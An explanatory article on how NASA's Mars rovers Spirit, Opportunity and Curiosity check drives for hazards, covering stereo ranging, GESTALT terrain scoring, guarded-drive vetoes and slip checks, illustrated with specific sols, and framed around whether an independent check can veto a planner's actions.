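# Independent hazard checks on Mars rovers, and whether a separate sensing layer can veto a learned agent's actions

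## How a rover's drive is checked, and what can be separate about a check

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the American Mars rovers, wheeled robots that explore the planet's surface. JPL engineers radio each rover its driving commands. Software on board can then test a proposed drive against stereo images of the ground ahead and reject it if the ground looks dangerous. This is a hazard check, which tests an action against a description of danger before the action starts.

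In a rover, as in many other machines, a planner proposes what to do next and another part can stop it. The planner may be a person, a search algorithm or a model that has learned from data. On 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove a route that a generative AI model had planned, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. A check adds protection only where it catches the planner's mistakes, so its value depends heavily on what the two have in common. JPL's engineers documented this in unusual detail for Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in January 2004.

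### Why the check has to be on board

Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, too far for anyone to steer a rover by joystick, as NASA JPL points out. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) put the round trip for a radio signal at 8 to 42 minutes in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*. The Moon is close enough for live control, and in the 1970s Soviet drivers on Earth steered the two Lunokhod rovers across more than 40 km of it.

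Besides the delay, time on the ground antennas that communicate with spacecraft is scarce. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues explain in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the team therefore usually commanded each rover once per sol, a Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. The team sent a sequence of commands in the morning. The rover carried it out alone, typically within four hours around local noon, and sent back its images at the end of the sol. If the team had mistakenly directed a rover towards a ledge, they would find out hours after the rover had reached it.

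The people planning the drive also had incomplete information. Images from orbit could not show a 20 cm rock, which was big enough to count as an obstacle. From the rover, a slight rise 50 m ahead could hide several metres of terrain, and on a slope the vehicle could slide off its planned line. An onboard check has an advantage over even a careful planner because it uses pictures that the rover takes during the drive, of ground a few metres away.

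### Measuring the ground with two cameras

Those pictures come from stereo cameras. *Mars Exploration Rover Engineering Cameras* (Maki, Bell and colleagues, 2003) describes two kinds that matter for driving. The Hazcams (hazard avoidance cameras) are wide-angle pairs on the front and back of the rover's body, about half a metre above the ground. They cannot turn. The Navcams (navigation cameras) are a pair on top of the mast, about a metre and a half up. They have a narrower view that reaches farther, and operators can point them.

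Two cameras side by side see the same rock in slightly different places, and the nearer the rock, the larger the shift. Engineers call this shift the disparity and count it in pixels. The software first aligns the two images so that matching points lie on the same row, then slides a small patch of one image along that row of the other until it finds the best match. Distance follows from similar triangles, as Kim, Ansar and colleagues (2005), in *Performance Analysis and Validation of a Stereo Vision System*, show for the stereo software that flew on these rovers:

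range = focal length × baseline / disparity

Here the focal length is in pixels and the baseline is the distance between the two lenses. A Navcam has a focal length of 14.67 mm and pixels 12 thousandths of a millimetre wide, which makes about 1,220 pixels. With a baseline of 0.20 m, a rock 10 m away shifts by about 24 pixels and a rock 5 m away by about 49. A Hazcam's focal length is only about 465 pixels and its baseline 0.10 m, so a rock 3 m away shifts by 15 or 16 pixels. (For the Hazcams the formula is an approximation. Their lenses are nearly fish-eye, and the software corrects for this with a special lens model.)

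The same error in disparity causes a larger error in range as distance grows. Kim and colleagues derive that the range error equals the disparity error times the square of the range, divided by the product of focal length and baseline. In a test with full-size images, they measured a typical disparity error of 0.32 pixel. To save computing time, the rovers shrank their images from 1,024 pixels across to 256 before matching them, which cut the effective focal length to a quarter. If the same 0.32 pixel applies to the shrunken images, a Hazcam range is uncertain by about 3 cm at 1 m, 25 cm at 3 m and 70 cm at 5 m. A wider baseline would reduce the error, but it would also increase the minimum distance the cameras can measure and make the two views less alike, and so harder to match.

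Matching fails in some places, and the software discards doubtful points. In *Mars exploration rover engineering cameras*, Eisenman, Liebe and colleagues expected 50 to 80 percent of an image to yield good range data. The software sorts the remaining points into a height map, which is a grid of ground elevations around the rover. A program called GESTALT grades each part of the grid for slope, roughness and steps.

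### Three layers of checks

Spirit and Opportunity had three layers of protection, the last of which was looking at the ground ahead. The simplest layer was command limits, which applied whatever the terrain. A drive had to finish within a set time and before a set hour of the day, and it could not begin while the robotic arm was out or the rover was communicating. Another limit ended a drive if the rover kept repeating movements without making progress.

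Reactive checks monitored the vehicle itself. Eight times a second, software compared the rover's tilt, suspension angles and motor currents with preset limits, and stopped the wheels if a reading passed its limit. At its usual speed of 3.7 cm per second, a rover moves less than half a centimetre between readings. Operators set the limits conservatively. The rovers could tilt to 45 degrees before tipping over, but Spirit once halted on a hummock at just over 22 degrees, and the team raised the limit for the next day's drive, as Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues recount in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*.

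A reactive check can respond only after trouble has begun. Tilt sensors register a slope only once the rover is on it. So the designers added predictive checks, which use the height map to look for steps, steep slopes and rough ground before the wheels reach them.

Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006), in *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software*, divide the resulting faults into two classes. If the navigation software finds no safe path, the rover records a "goal error", which means it has not reached its destination but is still safe. If the tilt or a motor current exceeds its limit, the rover records a "motion error" and blocks further driving until people on Earth have analysed what happened. A fallback action is what a system does after a check has intervened. Here it is usually to stop, which suits a slow vehicle that can stand still overnight. Operators could also write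 a different fallback into the day's commands. For example, when Opportunity's suspension angles revealed a hole that nobody had seen in advance, the rover could back up several metres and continue with its hazard avoidance switched on.

The predictive check was optional and slow, often taking two to three minutes to process one stereo pair. A rover could drive 124 m in an hour without it, compared with 10 to 36 m with it. The distances that Maimone and colleagues list for the two rovers up to August 2005 total about 10.7 km, and the predictive check was running for about a quarter of that. On the rest, people judged the ground in advance, and the command limits and reactive checks were the only automatic protection.

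### Refusing a drive and choosing one

A rover can use the same assessment of the ground to veto a path or to choose one. In a guarded drive, operators on Earth specify the exact path, and the onboard check can refuse it. This is a veto because it stops a proposed action without replacing it. In autonomous navigation, operators specify only a destination. The rover compares dozens of possible arcs and turns, weighs how safe each looks against how directly it leads to the goal, and drives the best one.

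A veto keeps the rover on a predictable path, but Leger and colleagues call guarded moves "more brittle" because a single obstacle can end the day's drive. A rover that chooses its own path can steer around the obstacle.

The rover uses the same cameras, code and computer in both modes, but they check someone else's work only in a guarded drive. In that mode, a person plans the path after studying other images hours earlier, and the onboard map provides a second assessment of the ground. When the rover chooses its own path, the terrain map is part of the planner. If a rock is missing from the map, the software may select a path over it, and there is no second map to show the mistake.

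### Five things that can be separate

The Hazcams are sensors that feed the navigation software, although they are often described as a safety layer separate from it. Maki and colleagues call them the terrain-sensing component of the rover's obstacle avoidance. A camera cannot stop a drive by itself. A check can be separate from a planner in five respects: its sensor, its code, its computer, its definition of danger and its authority to stop the rover. It may be separate in some of these respects but not others.

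On Spirit, the sensors were partly separate. People planned drives mostly from mast-camera images, while the onboard check used the Hazcams. On Opportunity, the soil was too fine-grained for the Hazcams to resolve, so the check used the Navcams, which the planners also relied on. Even Spirit's separation was limited, because Hazcams and Navcams have the same type of detector and the same red filter, and both depend on sunlight and visible texture. A tilt sensor or a motor-current reading is more separate because it does not use a camera.

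The rovers used the same terrain-assessment program for the veto and for choosing a path. Spirit's team also ran the rovers' hazard software on Earth to build obstacle maps for planning, so a flaw in it could affect both the human plan and the onboard check of that plan. The planners had some protection because they also measured rocks and inspected the images themselves.

All the rover's software ran on one 20 MHz processor. Its dozens of tasks shared a single address space, so the hardware did not protect one program's memory from another's. A crash or corrupted memory could disable both path selection and hazard checking at once.

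The definition of danger is easy to overlook because it isn't a physical part of the rover. The onboard check looked for geometric hazards, meaning dangers visible in the shape of the ground. Its usual limit for a step was 20 cm, and the people planning drives also treated anything taller than 20 cm as an obstacle. The software could not recognise loose sand, which people could identify by its appearance, although not reliably. A check with its own cameras, its own computer and code from an independent team would still have passed a smooth patch of sand in which the wheels spin without moving the rover, if it had used the same definition.

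During a drive, a stop triggered by the check was final because nobody could reach the rover to overrule it. Before the drive, operators decided whether the predictive check would run and where to set its limits, and they could change both afterwards. A veto is weaker if the planner can switch it off. The arrangement was reasonable here because the planners were engineers answerable for the vehicle, but it would need to be reconsidered if the planner were software with access to the same settings.

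### Missed hazards, false stops and shared blind spots

A check can err by passing an unsafe action (a missed hazard) or by refusing a safe one (a false stop). Stricter limits generally reduce missed hazards but increase false stops.

JPL accepted many false stops. Spirit's first software treated low mounds, about the size of a baseball pitcher's mound, as impassable, and it mistook changes from flat to sloping ground for hazards. Engineers had found and fixed the slope problem in field tests before landing, but they flew the older version because, as Leger and colleagues write, the fault did not endanger the vehicle. They replaced it in April 2004. Even later, according to Maimone and colleagues, people could "very often" drive safely through areas that the software marked unsafe. Accepting false stops was sensible because a false stop usually wastes part of a day, while a missed hazard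 can mean losing the rover, since nobody can repair it. But every additional check with a veto adds its own false stops. Two independent checks that each refuse 5 percent of safe drives will together refuse nearly 10 percent.

How much a second check reduces missed hazards depends on how independent its errors are of the planner's. As a hypothetical example, suppose a planner proposes an unsafe drive 1 time in 100, and a check misses 1 hazard in 100. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1 drive in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

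Now suppose that half of the planner's errors fall in a shared blind spot, where the check misses the same hazards because it relies on the same data, code or assumption as the planner. The check catches none of those errors but still catches 99 in 100 of the others. Planner and check then both fail on 1/100 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100) of drives, or about 1 in 200. Over 1,000 drives, the planner makes about ten mistakes in either case. There is roughly a one-in-ten chance that any get past the check if the errors are independent, but about five get past it with the shared blind spot.

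| Share of planner's errors in a shared blind spot | Both fail, if the check otherwise misses 1 hazard in 100 | Both fail, if it otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 990 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Making the check ten times better at detecting the hazards it can already detect helps a great deal in the first row and almost not at all in the last. Once the blind spot is large, only shrinking it helps much, which requires changing whatever the planner and the check share. Ordinary testing can hide this problem. An engineer who tests the check on a field of rocks will measure a miss rate of 1 in 100, which may well be accurate for rocks, but the same check misses slightly more than half of the mistakes this planner actually makes.

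## Spirit's guarded drives: a stereo check that could refuse a command from Earth

On Spirit, GESTALT (Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain), the program that grades the terrain map, could veto a guarded drive. JPL based it on Morphin, an algorithm from Carnegie Mellon University. Which rocks GESTALT could detect depended on how it turned two photographs into a score for each patch of ground.

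### From two photographs to a grid

The rover stands still while it assesses the ground. Its cameras need about five seconds to read out a full-size image, so they usually merge every four rows of pixels into one as they read. Software then averages along the rows to produce a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Biesiadecki and colleagues report that JPL's engineers used pictures half as wide during most of their tests on Earth, then switched after seeing that the larger size gave better maps from Mars images.

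Goldberg, Maimone and Matthies (2002), in *Stereo Vision and Rover Navigation Software for Planetary Exploration*, describe how the program next matches the two pictures by comparing patches of 7 by 7 pixels and filters out unreliable matches. It drops a match if the neighbouring positions fit about as well, which happens where a surface looks the same all over. It also repeats the search from the right image to the left and drops any match on which the two searches disagree. Finally, it removes small isolated groups of points.

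Each surviving match becomes a point with three coordinates. Spirit's Hazcams produced an average of 15,000 points per image pair over roughly the first year, according to Maimone and colleagues. Sojourner, the small rover that landed in 1997, measured at most 20 points per pair by projecting laser stripes onto the ground.

GESTALT sorts the points into a 10 m by 10 m grid centred on the rover, with cells 20 cm wide. For each cell it stores ten numbers instead of the points themselves: the count of points, the sums of their x, y and z coordinates, and the sums of the squares and products of those coordinates. These are enough to fit a plane by least squares. The program can also add the numbers from neighbouring cells to fit a plane to a larger patch of ground without going back to the images.

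### How a cell gets its score

A 20 cm cell is much smaller than the rover, whose solar panels span about 2.6 m. GESTALT therefore grades each cell by the ground that would lie under the whole vehicle if the rover were centred there. It fits a plane to a disc of ground 2.6 m across, which covers about 130 cells.

Three tests follow. The tilt test compares the slope of the plane with a limit, typically 20 degrees. The roughness test compares the root-mean-square distance of the points from the plane with a limit, typically 7 cm. The step test takes the largest height difference between cells in the disc, corrected for tilt and for the rover's wheelbase, and compares it with 20 cm.

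Each test can catch ground that the other two would pass. Suppose a rock 25 cm high fills a single cell in the middle of an otherwise level disc. The disc has about 130 cells, so the roughness is only 25/√130, or 2.2 cm, and the plane stays level. Only the step test rejects the cell. If flat stones 15 cm high cover half of the disc instead, no step reaches 20 cm, but the roughness is 7.5 cm and the roughness test rejects the cell.

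The program converts each measurement into a "goodness" value between 0 and 255 and keeps the lowest of the three. As an illustration, let the score fall in a straight line from 255 on perfect ground to 0 at the limit:

score = 255 × (1 − measurement / limit)

A cell with a 12 cm step, a tilt of 10 degrees and a roughness of 5 cm then scores as follows.

| Test | Measurement | Limit | Share of limit | Score |
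|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 12 cm | 20 cm | 60% | 102 |
| Tilt | 10° | 20° | 50% | 128 |
| Roughness | 5 cm | 7 cm | 71% | 73 |

The cell gets 73, the score for roughness, even though the step is the largest measurement in centimetres. The real scale was also linear, but its end points may have differed from the ones used here. In the 2002 version, for example, a step smaller than a third of the rover's clearance height did not lower the score.

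Keeping the lowest score matters because an average could hide a serious hazard. The three scores in the table, for the uneven patch, average 101. The cell with the lone 25 cm rock would score 0 for its step, 255 for tilt and about 175 for roughness, an average of about 143. Averaging would therefore rate the rock as better ground than the merely uneven patch.

Because the disc is large, a rock lowers the scores of cells all around it, which enlarges the rock on the map by about half the rover's width in every direction. The software can then treat the rover as a single point and check only the cells that its centre will cross. This enlargement also keeps the rover in places where it has room to turn on the spot.

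The disc also made the check too strict, because the first software on Mars looked for 20 cm height differences anywhere within it. A mound that rises 20 cm over the 1.3 m from its edge to its top has a slope of less than 9 degrees, under half the tilt limit. This explains Spirit's false stops at low mounds. Maimone and colleagues also describe a smaller disc for the step test, based on the area the six wheels occupy.

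Any check that relies on images needs a rule for cells with too little data, because a missing measurement may mean either harmless ground or a hazard that the cameras failed to capture. In the 2002 version, the program used the fitted plane only if at least half of the cells in a disc contained more than one point. Goldberg and colleagues list example settings, which date from before the landings and which engineers could adjust. In these settings, an unknown cell scored 11 and every cell on a path had to score above 10, so missing data made a path unattractive but did not rule it out.

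### One map, used to choose or to refuse

When the rover selects its own path, it uses the finished map to compare candidate paths. Maimone, Johnson and colleagues count 48 candidates in each driving cycle in *Autonomous Navigation Results from the Mars Exploration Rover (MER) Mission*: 23 forward arcs, 23 backward arcs and two turns on the spot. Biesiadecki and colleagues later give the usual number as 96, including turns followed by a straight drive.

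The program adds up the scores of the cells along each candidate path. It then favours paths that lead towards the goal and paths close to the current steering direction, and picks the best. If the best path falls below a threshold, the rover photographs the ground in the opposite direction and considers paths there too. The drive ends only if none of those is acceptable either.

In a guarded drive, the program builds the same map but scores only the arc that the engineers commanded, and it does not use the direction of the goal. Biesiadecki and colleagues call a refusal a "veto."

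The rover makes this assessment before it moves. In GESTALT's basic cycle, as Goldberg and colleagues describe it, the rover then drives a short step without using its cameras to look for obstacles, so only the reactive checks protect it until the next stop. This is acceptable on Mars because rocks will not have moved in the half minute since the rover took its pictures.

Whether a rover could choose a path or only refuse one also depended on its cameras' view. Spirit's Hazcams covered an area wider than the rover, but were useful only out to 3 or 4 m. Opportunity relied on its Navcams, whose narrower view was wide enough to verify just one path several metres ahead. On its mostly rock-free plain, the team used them to check the nominal path and stop the rover if a hazard appeared. Opportunity's software could choose among dozens of arcs, but it had too little information about the alternatives,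 so the rover was doing something close to a guarded drive.

### The last metre of a drive

Engineers needed guarded drives mainly because of the robotic arm. Before lowering the arm at a new location, they had to know what the ground there looked like, and no camera could see the part of the arm's workspace under the rover. The rover therefore had to photograph its final position from 0.5 to 3 m away and then drive onto it. It also had to end the drive facing a particular way, because the mast interfered with radio communication at some headings.

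A long drive usually ended under the rover's own control, so nobody on Earth could predict exactly where it would stop. Engineers could specify a final heading and distance, but they could not guarantee that the ground in between would be clear. Letting the rover choose a different path would not have helped, because it might have stopped on ground the photograph did not show.

A veto suited this situation. The rover turned to the commanded heading, took a pair of Hazcam images, and drove a guarded arc of 50 to 100 cm to where the engineers needed it, or stayed where it was if the arc was unsafe. Leger and colleagues report that Spirit's early drives typically ended this way. During the long crossing to the Columbia Hills, the team rotated through four daily plans, and only one included the photograph that the arm required.

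Guarded driving therefore made up a tiny part of the journey. By 15 August 2005, Spirit had covered 36 m in this mode out of 4,798 m, and Opportunity 117 m out of 5,947 m. At 50 to 100 cm each, Spirit's 36 m would amount to between 36 and 72 arcs. On sol 436, for example, engineers commanded about 31 m of driving on steep ground and guarded half a metre of it. (Perseverance, which landed in 2021, also has a guarded mode that its operators rarely use.)

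Spirit and Opportunity drove roughly 2,730 m with the terrain assessment switched on, but only 153 m of that, or less than 6 percent, was guarded. The distance they covered safely with GESTALT is good evidence that the software could find its way around rocks, but very little of that distance tested it as a check on someone else's plan.

### The rock on sol 147

The best-documented refusal came in early June 2004, while Spirit was crossing the plains. The rover drove 52 m on sol 147, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Status 8 June 2004* (2004). Biesiadecki and colleagues report that the onboard terrain analysis, running during a guarded arc, stopped the rover from driving into a rock. They cite this as an example of how the final check after a long drive could be useful.

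The engineers had little chance of ruling out that rock in advance. On the plains, Spirit's estimate of its own position drifted by about 3 percent of the distance it drove. Over 52 m, that is about 1.6 m, more than the length of a typical guarded arc. Even if they had spotted the rock in the previous day's images, they could not have known whether the rover would hit it or pass beside it in the last metre of the drive. The Hazcams photographed the ground from where the rover had actually stopped, so this uncertainty did not matter.

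Biesiadecki and colleagues show the rock in a photograph but do not give its height. The rover could climb rocks more than 35 cm tall, although it had only 29 cm of clearance under its body, so the case shows that the check stopped a drive towards an obstacle, but not that the drive would have damaged the rover. It is also impossible to tell from a few dozen guarded arcs how often the check missed a hazard, because most of them probably crossed clear ground, where even a poor check would have let the rover proceed.

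If the rover refused a command and stopped short, it had no photograph of the ground now beneath it, and work with the arm would probably have had to wait.

Four sols earlier, on sol 143, a stop cut short a longer drive. SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Status 3 June 2004* (2004) records that Spirit drove 69 m on a path planned by engineers, switched to autonomous navigation, detected hazards close by and went no farther. The next day, engineers directed it another 24 m from the same spot, and the software again found the terrain beyond too rough. The engineers had evidently found a way out that the software had not. The software may have been too strict, or finding the safe route may have required seeing more than a few metres ahead. Either way, without the stop Spirit might have covered tens of metres more that day.

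### What the check cost in speed

Terrain assessment cut a rover's top speed from 124 m per hour to 36 on easy ground and 10 among obstacles. The wheels turned no more slowly, but the rover spent more time standing still.

The average speed is the length of a step divided by the time to assess the ground and drive the step. At the usual 3.7 cm per second, a 50 cm step takes about 14 seconds to drive. Maimone, Johnson and colleagues report that GESTALT typically computes for around 70 seconds per cycle, so the rover covers 0.5 m in 84 seconds, or about 21 m per hour. This matches their reported median speed of 0.6 cm per second. Leger and colleagues report a longer assessment time of about three minutes, which lowers the speed to 9 m per hour with 50 cm steps.

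From April 2004, new software let the rover drive faster by skipping several rounds of imaging when its existing map showed benign terrain ahead. However, the rover then relied for longer on its estimate of how far it had moved. Once an obstacle left the cameras' view, its position on the map was only as accurate as that estimate, which came from counting wheel turns.

A three-minute assessment added little time when only a single arc at the end of a drive was guarded. Guarding a whole 70 m drive, with an assessment every 50 to 150 cm, would have required between 47 and 140 assessments, or roughly two to seven hours at three minutes each. But energy and temperature usually limited driving to between one and a half and two hours a day.

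The team therefore drove without the check for as far as people could see that the ground was safe, then switched on autonomous navigation for the rest of the route. In an example from Biesiadecki and colleagues, a rover covers 50 m in the first 25 minutes and another 20 m in the next hour. Spirit did something similar on sol 145, when it drove 43 m under human direction and then 55 m by itself over two hours.

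Skipping the check left more work for engineers on Earth. In the first few months, they often needed up to ten hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 m. Later they could plan a drive of more than 100 m in two to four hours. They accepted the extra work because driving time on Mars was usually scarcer than planning time.

The rover's wheels slipped on slopes, so it needed visual odometry, which measures real movement by tracking ground features between images. With the rover's slow computer, visual odometry alone limited it to 10 m per hour, and adding terrain assessment to check for hazards reduced that to 6 m per hour, so the team usually used visual odometry without the hazard check. Engineers instead marked "keep-out zones" around the obstacles they could see, and the rover stopped if its position came too close to one. These zones protected it only from obstacles the engineers had already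 seen. The software also offered a guarded mode with visual odometry, which would have combined a veto with an accurate position, but neither rover had driven in it by August 2005.

### How separate the check was

Of the five kinds of separation, Spirit's guarded drive was strongest in sensing. In the engineers' older images, distance measurements became sparse beyond about 15 m for the Navcams and 50 m for the Pancams, a pair of mast cameras with a narrower view. The check used different cameras, but when and where the images were taken probably mattered more. A new Navcam pair from the same spot might also have shown the rock on sol 147. Re-examining the previous day's images by any method would still have left the rover's final position uncertain.

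The code was much less separate, because GESTALT also chose paths. On a typical long drive, it had just guided the rover to the start of the guarded arc. If it failed to recognise a certain kind of rock, it could have led the rover up to one and then approved the final metre over it.

The check and the path selector also shared the rover's single computer. Slow processing did not itself make a guarded arc dangerous, because the rover could not begin the arc until the assessment had finished, but it did lead engineers to switch the check on less often.

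The stereo check's definition of danger was hardly separate from the planners', because it applied their own 20 cm limit. It mainly corrected their knowledge of where the obstacles were, and it could not detect loose sand.

Once engineers had commanded a guarded arc, the software could stop it without human approval, and on sol 147 it did. But the engineers decided which arcs to guard. They had left the terrain assessment off for about 72 percent of the distance Spirit had driven by August 2005, so the stereo check could not have blocked a command on those stretches.

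## Sand, sharp rocks and featureless ground: what the stereo checks missed

Opportunity carried the same hazard cameras (Hazcams) as Spirit, but they could barely measure the ground on the plain of Meridiani. The rovers' software normally plans about 4 m ahead. Biesiadecki and colleagues report that at that distance, Hazcam images of 256 by 256 pixels showed no large features in the very fine soil, so the stereo software had few features to match. Maimone (2021), in *Evolution of Mars Rover Surface Navigation Autonomy*, lists the episode as a lesson under "Expect the Unexpected".

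Resolution explains much of the problem. The width of ground that one pixel covers is roughly

width = distance × field of view (in radians) / pixels across

A Hazcam spreads a 125-degree view over 256 pixels, so at 4 m one pixel covers 3.4 cm. A Navcam's view is 45 degrees, and one pixel covers 1.2 cm at the same distance. The difference is larger in the direction of travel, because the Hazcams are only half a metre above the ground and view it at a shallow angle. In that direction, one row of Hazcam pixels covers about 27 cm of ground, compared with about 4 cm for a row of Navcam pixels.

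The Hazcams returned too few measurements on sand without obvious features, so engineers moved the terrain assessment to the Navcams, whose stereo images worked even there. They could fix this problem because the missing measurements revealed it. Soft sand was harder to deal with, because cameras can map a ripple accurately without showing that wheels will sink into it.

### The ripple on sol 446

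By April 2005, Opportunity had spent about four months on long, fast drives and had crossed many ripples without trouble. On 26 April, sol 446, engineers commanded a 90 m drive. The rover had driven nearly 40 m backwards when its wheels began to slip on a ripple about a third of a metre tall and 2.5 m wide, according to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*. The wheels turned enough to cover the remaining 50 m, but the rover moved only 2 m. It stopped when a turn at the end of the drive failed. By then its wheels had dug more than 10 cm into the sand, and the team needed more than five weeks to free it, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005).

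No predictive check was running, because the engineers had commanded a blind drive. The rover was estimating its position by counting wheel turns, so its own records showed normal progress.

Switching on GESTALT, the program that grades the terrain map, would not have solved the underlying problem. Biesiadecki and colleagues do not class the ripple as a geometric hazard. JPL's dimensions imply that its sides sloped at about 15 degrees on average, below the usual 20-degree tilt limit. The step or roughness test might still have rejected it, since the original settings were strict enough to reject low mounds, but those tests would also have rejected a firm ripple of the same shape.

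A height map predicts a safe drive only if the ground keeps its shape under a wheel, as rock does. Loose sand gives way when a wheel pushes back against it to move the rover forward. The wheel then digs out the sand beneath it and sinks, so the map no longer matches the surface. The engineers had also assumed that the ground would hold, because every ripple had held until that day.

### Slopes that look alike

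Because the software could not recognise sand, planners drew keep-out zones by hand around any patch that worried them. This relied on dangerous sand looking different from safe sand, and sometimes it does not. On sol 399, Spirit reached 100 percent slip on a 16-degree slope, so its wheels turned but it made no progress. A few metres farther on, it slipped only 20 percent on a steeper 19-degree slope. Biesiadecki and colleagues found "no discernible difference in the character of the surface".

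*Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, reports that JPL's tables of expected slip, based on tests on Earth, worked well on the pure sand of the crater where Opportunity landed. The engineers had no such tables for bare bedrock or for mixtures of rock and sand, where slip was hardest to predict.

Sometimes the dangerous material is hidden. In spring 2009, Spirit was driving along the edge of a small crater, at a place the team called Troy, when its wheels broke through a crust into loose sand. Arvidson and Bell (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, describe the crust as thin and rich in sulfate. Sand partly or almost completely buried four of the six wheels, and slip reached 95 to 98 percent, according to Arvidson (2010), in *A Dynamic Model for Assessing Rover Mobility*. The rover's body may also have been resting on a rock.

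Physics Today's *Spirit lives on Mars* (2010) notes that one of Spirit's wheels had already stopped working in 2006 and that another failed in November 2009 during the attempts to free the rover. Spirit never drove away, and on 26 January 2010 NASA declared it a "stationary research platform" (quoted in Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit*).

### Measuring movement instead of shape

After sol 446, the team relied on visual odometry to stop Opportunity from burying itself again. The software had been on board since landing, but the mission had not planned to depend on it.

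The program first picks out corner-like points in a pair of Navcam images and uses stereo to find each point's position in three dimensions. The rover then drives a short step, usually no more than 75 cm, so that the next pair of images overlaps the first by at least 60 percent. From the wheel turns, the program predicts where each point should now appear. It searches near that spot and measures the point's new position. If the ground has stayed still, a single rotation R and a single shift T should account for all the points:

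new position = R × old position + T + measurement error

To find wrong matches, the program repeatedly takes a small random set of points, such as six, calculates the motion they imply and counts how many other points fit that motion. It keeps the motion that fits the most points, then refines it, giving less weight to points whose positions are uncertain. In the early years it tracked an average of 73 points per step on Spirit and 87 on Opportunity.

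JPL tested the method on Earth with a model of the rover on a rocky 2.45 m course, where slip reached 85 percent. Its position error stayed below 1 percent of the distance driven. An estimate from wheel turns and the rover's motion sensors was already more than 10 percent off after 1.4 m.

With the real movement known, slip is easy to calculate:

slip = 1 − distance moved / distance commanded

If the rover tries to drive 40 cm and moves 20 cm, slip is 50 percent. On the ripple, it was 1 − 2/50, or 96 percent. Slip can exceed 100 percent if the vehicle slides backwards. Spirit measured 125 percent on sol 206 while trying to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees, so it slid 25 cm downhill for every metre its wheels drove uphill.

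Curiosity, a larger rover that landed in 2012, uses a stricter definition of slip. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues) defines it as the distance between where the rover should be and where it is, divided by the length of the commanded path. If the rover advances a full metre as commanded but slides 30 cm sideways, this formula gives 30 percent slip, while counting only forward progress gives none. Such a slide could carry the rover into a rock beside its path.

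Visual odometry at every step was too slow for long drives, so the team introduced slip checks. The rover drove blind for up to 5 m, then measured its slip over a 20 cm step, and stopped if it had made too little progress. At the usual speed, with three minutes for each measurement, the rover would cover nearly 60 m per hour, compared with 10 m per hour using visual odometry at every step. If its wheels started to spin just after one check, they would spin for about 5 m before the next, instead of 50 m.

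The method needs texture, and sand has little. While freeing Opportunity, engineers found that the rover's own wheel tracks gave the program enough points to follow. Afterwards they often drove the rover backwards so the Navcams had a clear view of the tracks.

On Opportunity, the slip check was hardly separate from the terrain check in hardware, since both used the Navcams and ran on the rover's only computer. The terrain check tested the shape of the ground, while the slip check tested whether the rover had moved as commanded. The slip check could therefore respond to soft sand without recognising it, but only after the rover had driven onto it. That delay is tolerable in sand because wheels sink gradually, over metres of driving, but it would make the check useless at the edge of a cliff.

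### Stops on sols 454 and 603

Spirit's team had already learned to value slip measurements. On sol 339, a potato-sized rock jammed in one of the rover's wheels as it drove through loose sand and stones, and the team spent a week getting it out. On sol 454, on similar ground, Spirit measured more than 90 percent slip and halted. Images showed that the wheels had dug in by nearly their radius and that several rocks were about to fall into them. The team backed the rover out and found another way up the hill.

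On sol 603, in October 2005, Opportunity's slip check ended a planned 45 m drive after the first 5 m. It had measured 44.5 percent slip, above the team's 40 percent limit, as Mars Daily's *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports. According to Maimone's figures, the rover had advanced about 4 m in those 5 m, an average slip of only 20 percent. The higher reading at the end suggests that traction was getting worse, which an average over the whole segment would have partly hidden. Two sols later the rover drove back onto firm rock.

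| Drive | What ended it | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit, sol 339 | A rock jammed a wheel | 1 week |
| Spirit, sol 454 | Measured slip above 90% | 1 day |
| Opportunity, sol 446 | A turn failed after 50 m of wheel spin | 5 weeks |
| Opportunity, sol 603 | Measured slip of 44.5% | 1 day |
| Curiosity, sol 672 | A slip check, prompted by high motor current | 1 day |

The recovery times Maimone reports are not a controlled comparison, because the ground differed each time and nobody knows how deep the rovers would have dug without the stops. But on sols 454 and 672 the wheels were already sinking, so a longer drive could hardly have helped.

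Curiosity's stop on sol 672 relied on both motor current and wheel slip. Its team had set the rover to measure slip only occasionally, but to do so immediately if the average motor current rose, because wheels need more power when they dig in. JPL had added the current check to the earlier rovers after Opportunity was stuck in the ripple for a long time.

A slip limit can cause false stops like any other limit. Spirit's engineers found a 40 percent limit too sensitive on the hills, so they raised it until only near-total slip would halt the rover. Curiosity's usual limits are 60 percent for a single measurement and 40 percent for two in a row, and planners can change them for each drive. On sol 2086 it stopped at 64.8 percent while climbing past a steep rock. The planners raised the limit to 90 percent for the next day's attempt. Curiosity then slipped 98.7 percent, made no forward progress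 and stopped again. Two sols later it backed up a metre and took another route. The planners' first judgement was wrong, but it did little harm because they had raised the limit instead of removing it.

In Curiosity's first seven years, the slip limit ended 11 of 738 attempted drives, and the terrain map ended 8, including 5 guarded drives. These totals do not show which check is better, because visual odometry ran on 692 driving days, while at most a third of the drives used a mode in which the terrain map could stop the rover.

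Even with slip checks, Opportunity dug itself into sand again in May 2006, after almost 24 m of wheel spin, according to *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006). The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that this time the rover ended the drive when it detected that it was making no progress, and that only its rear wheels had sunk deeply.

### Rocks too small to count

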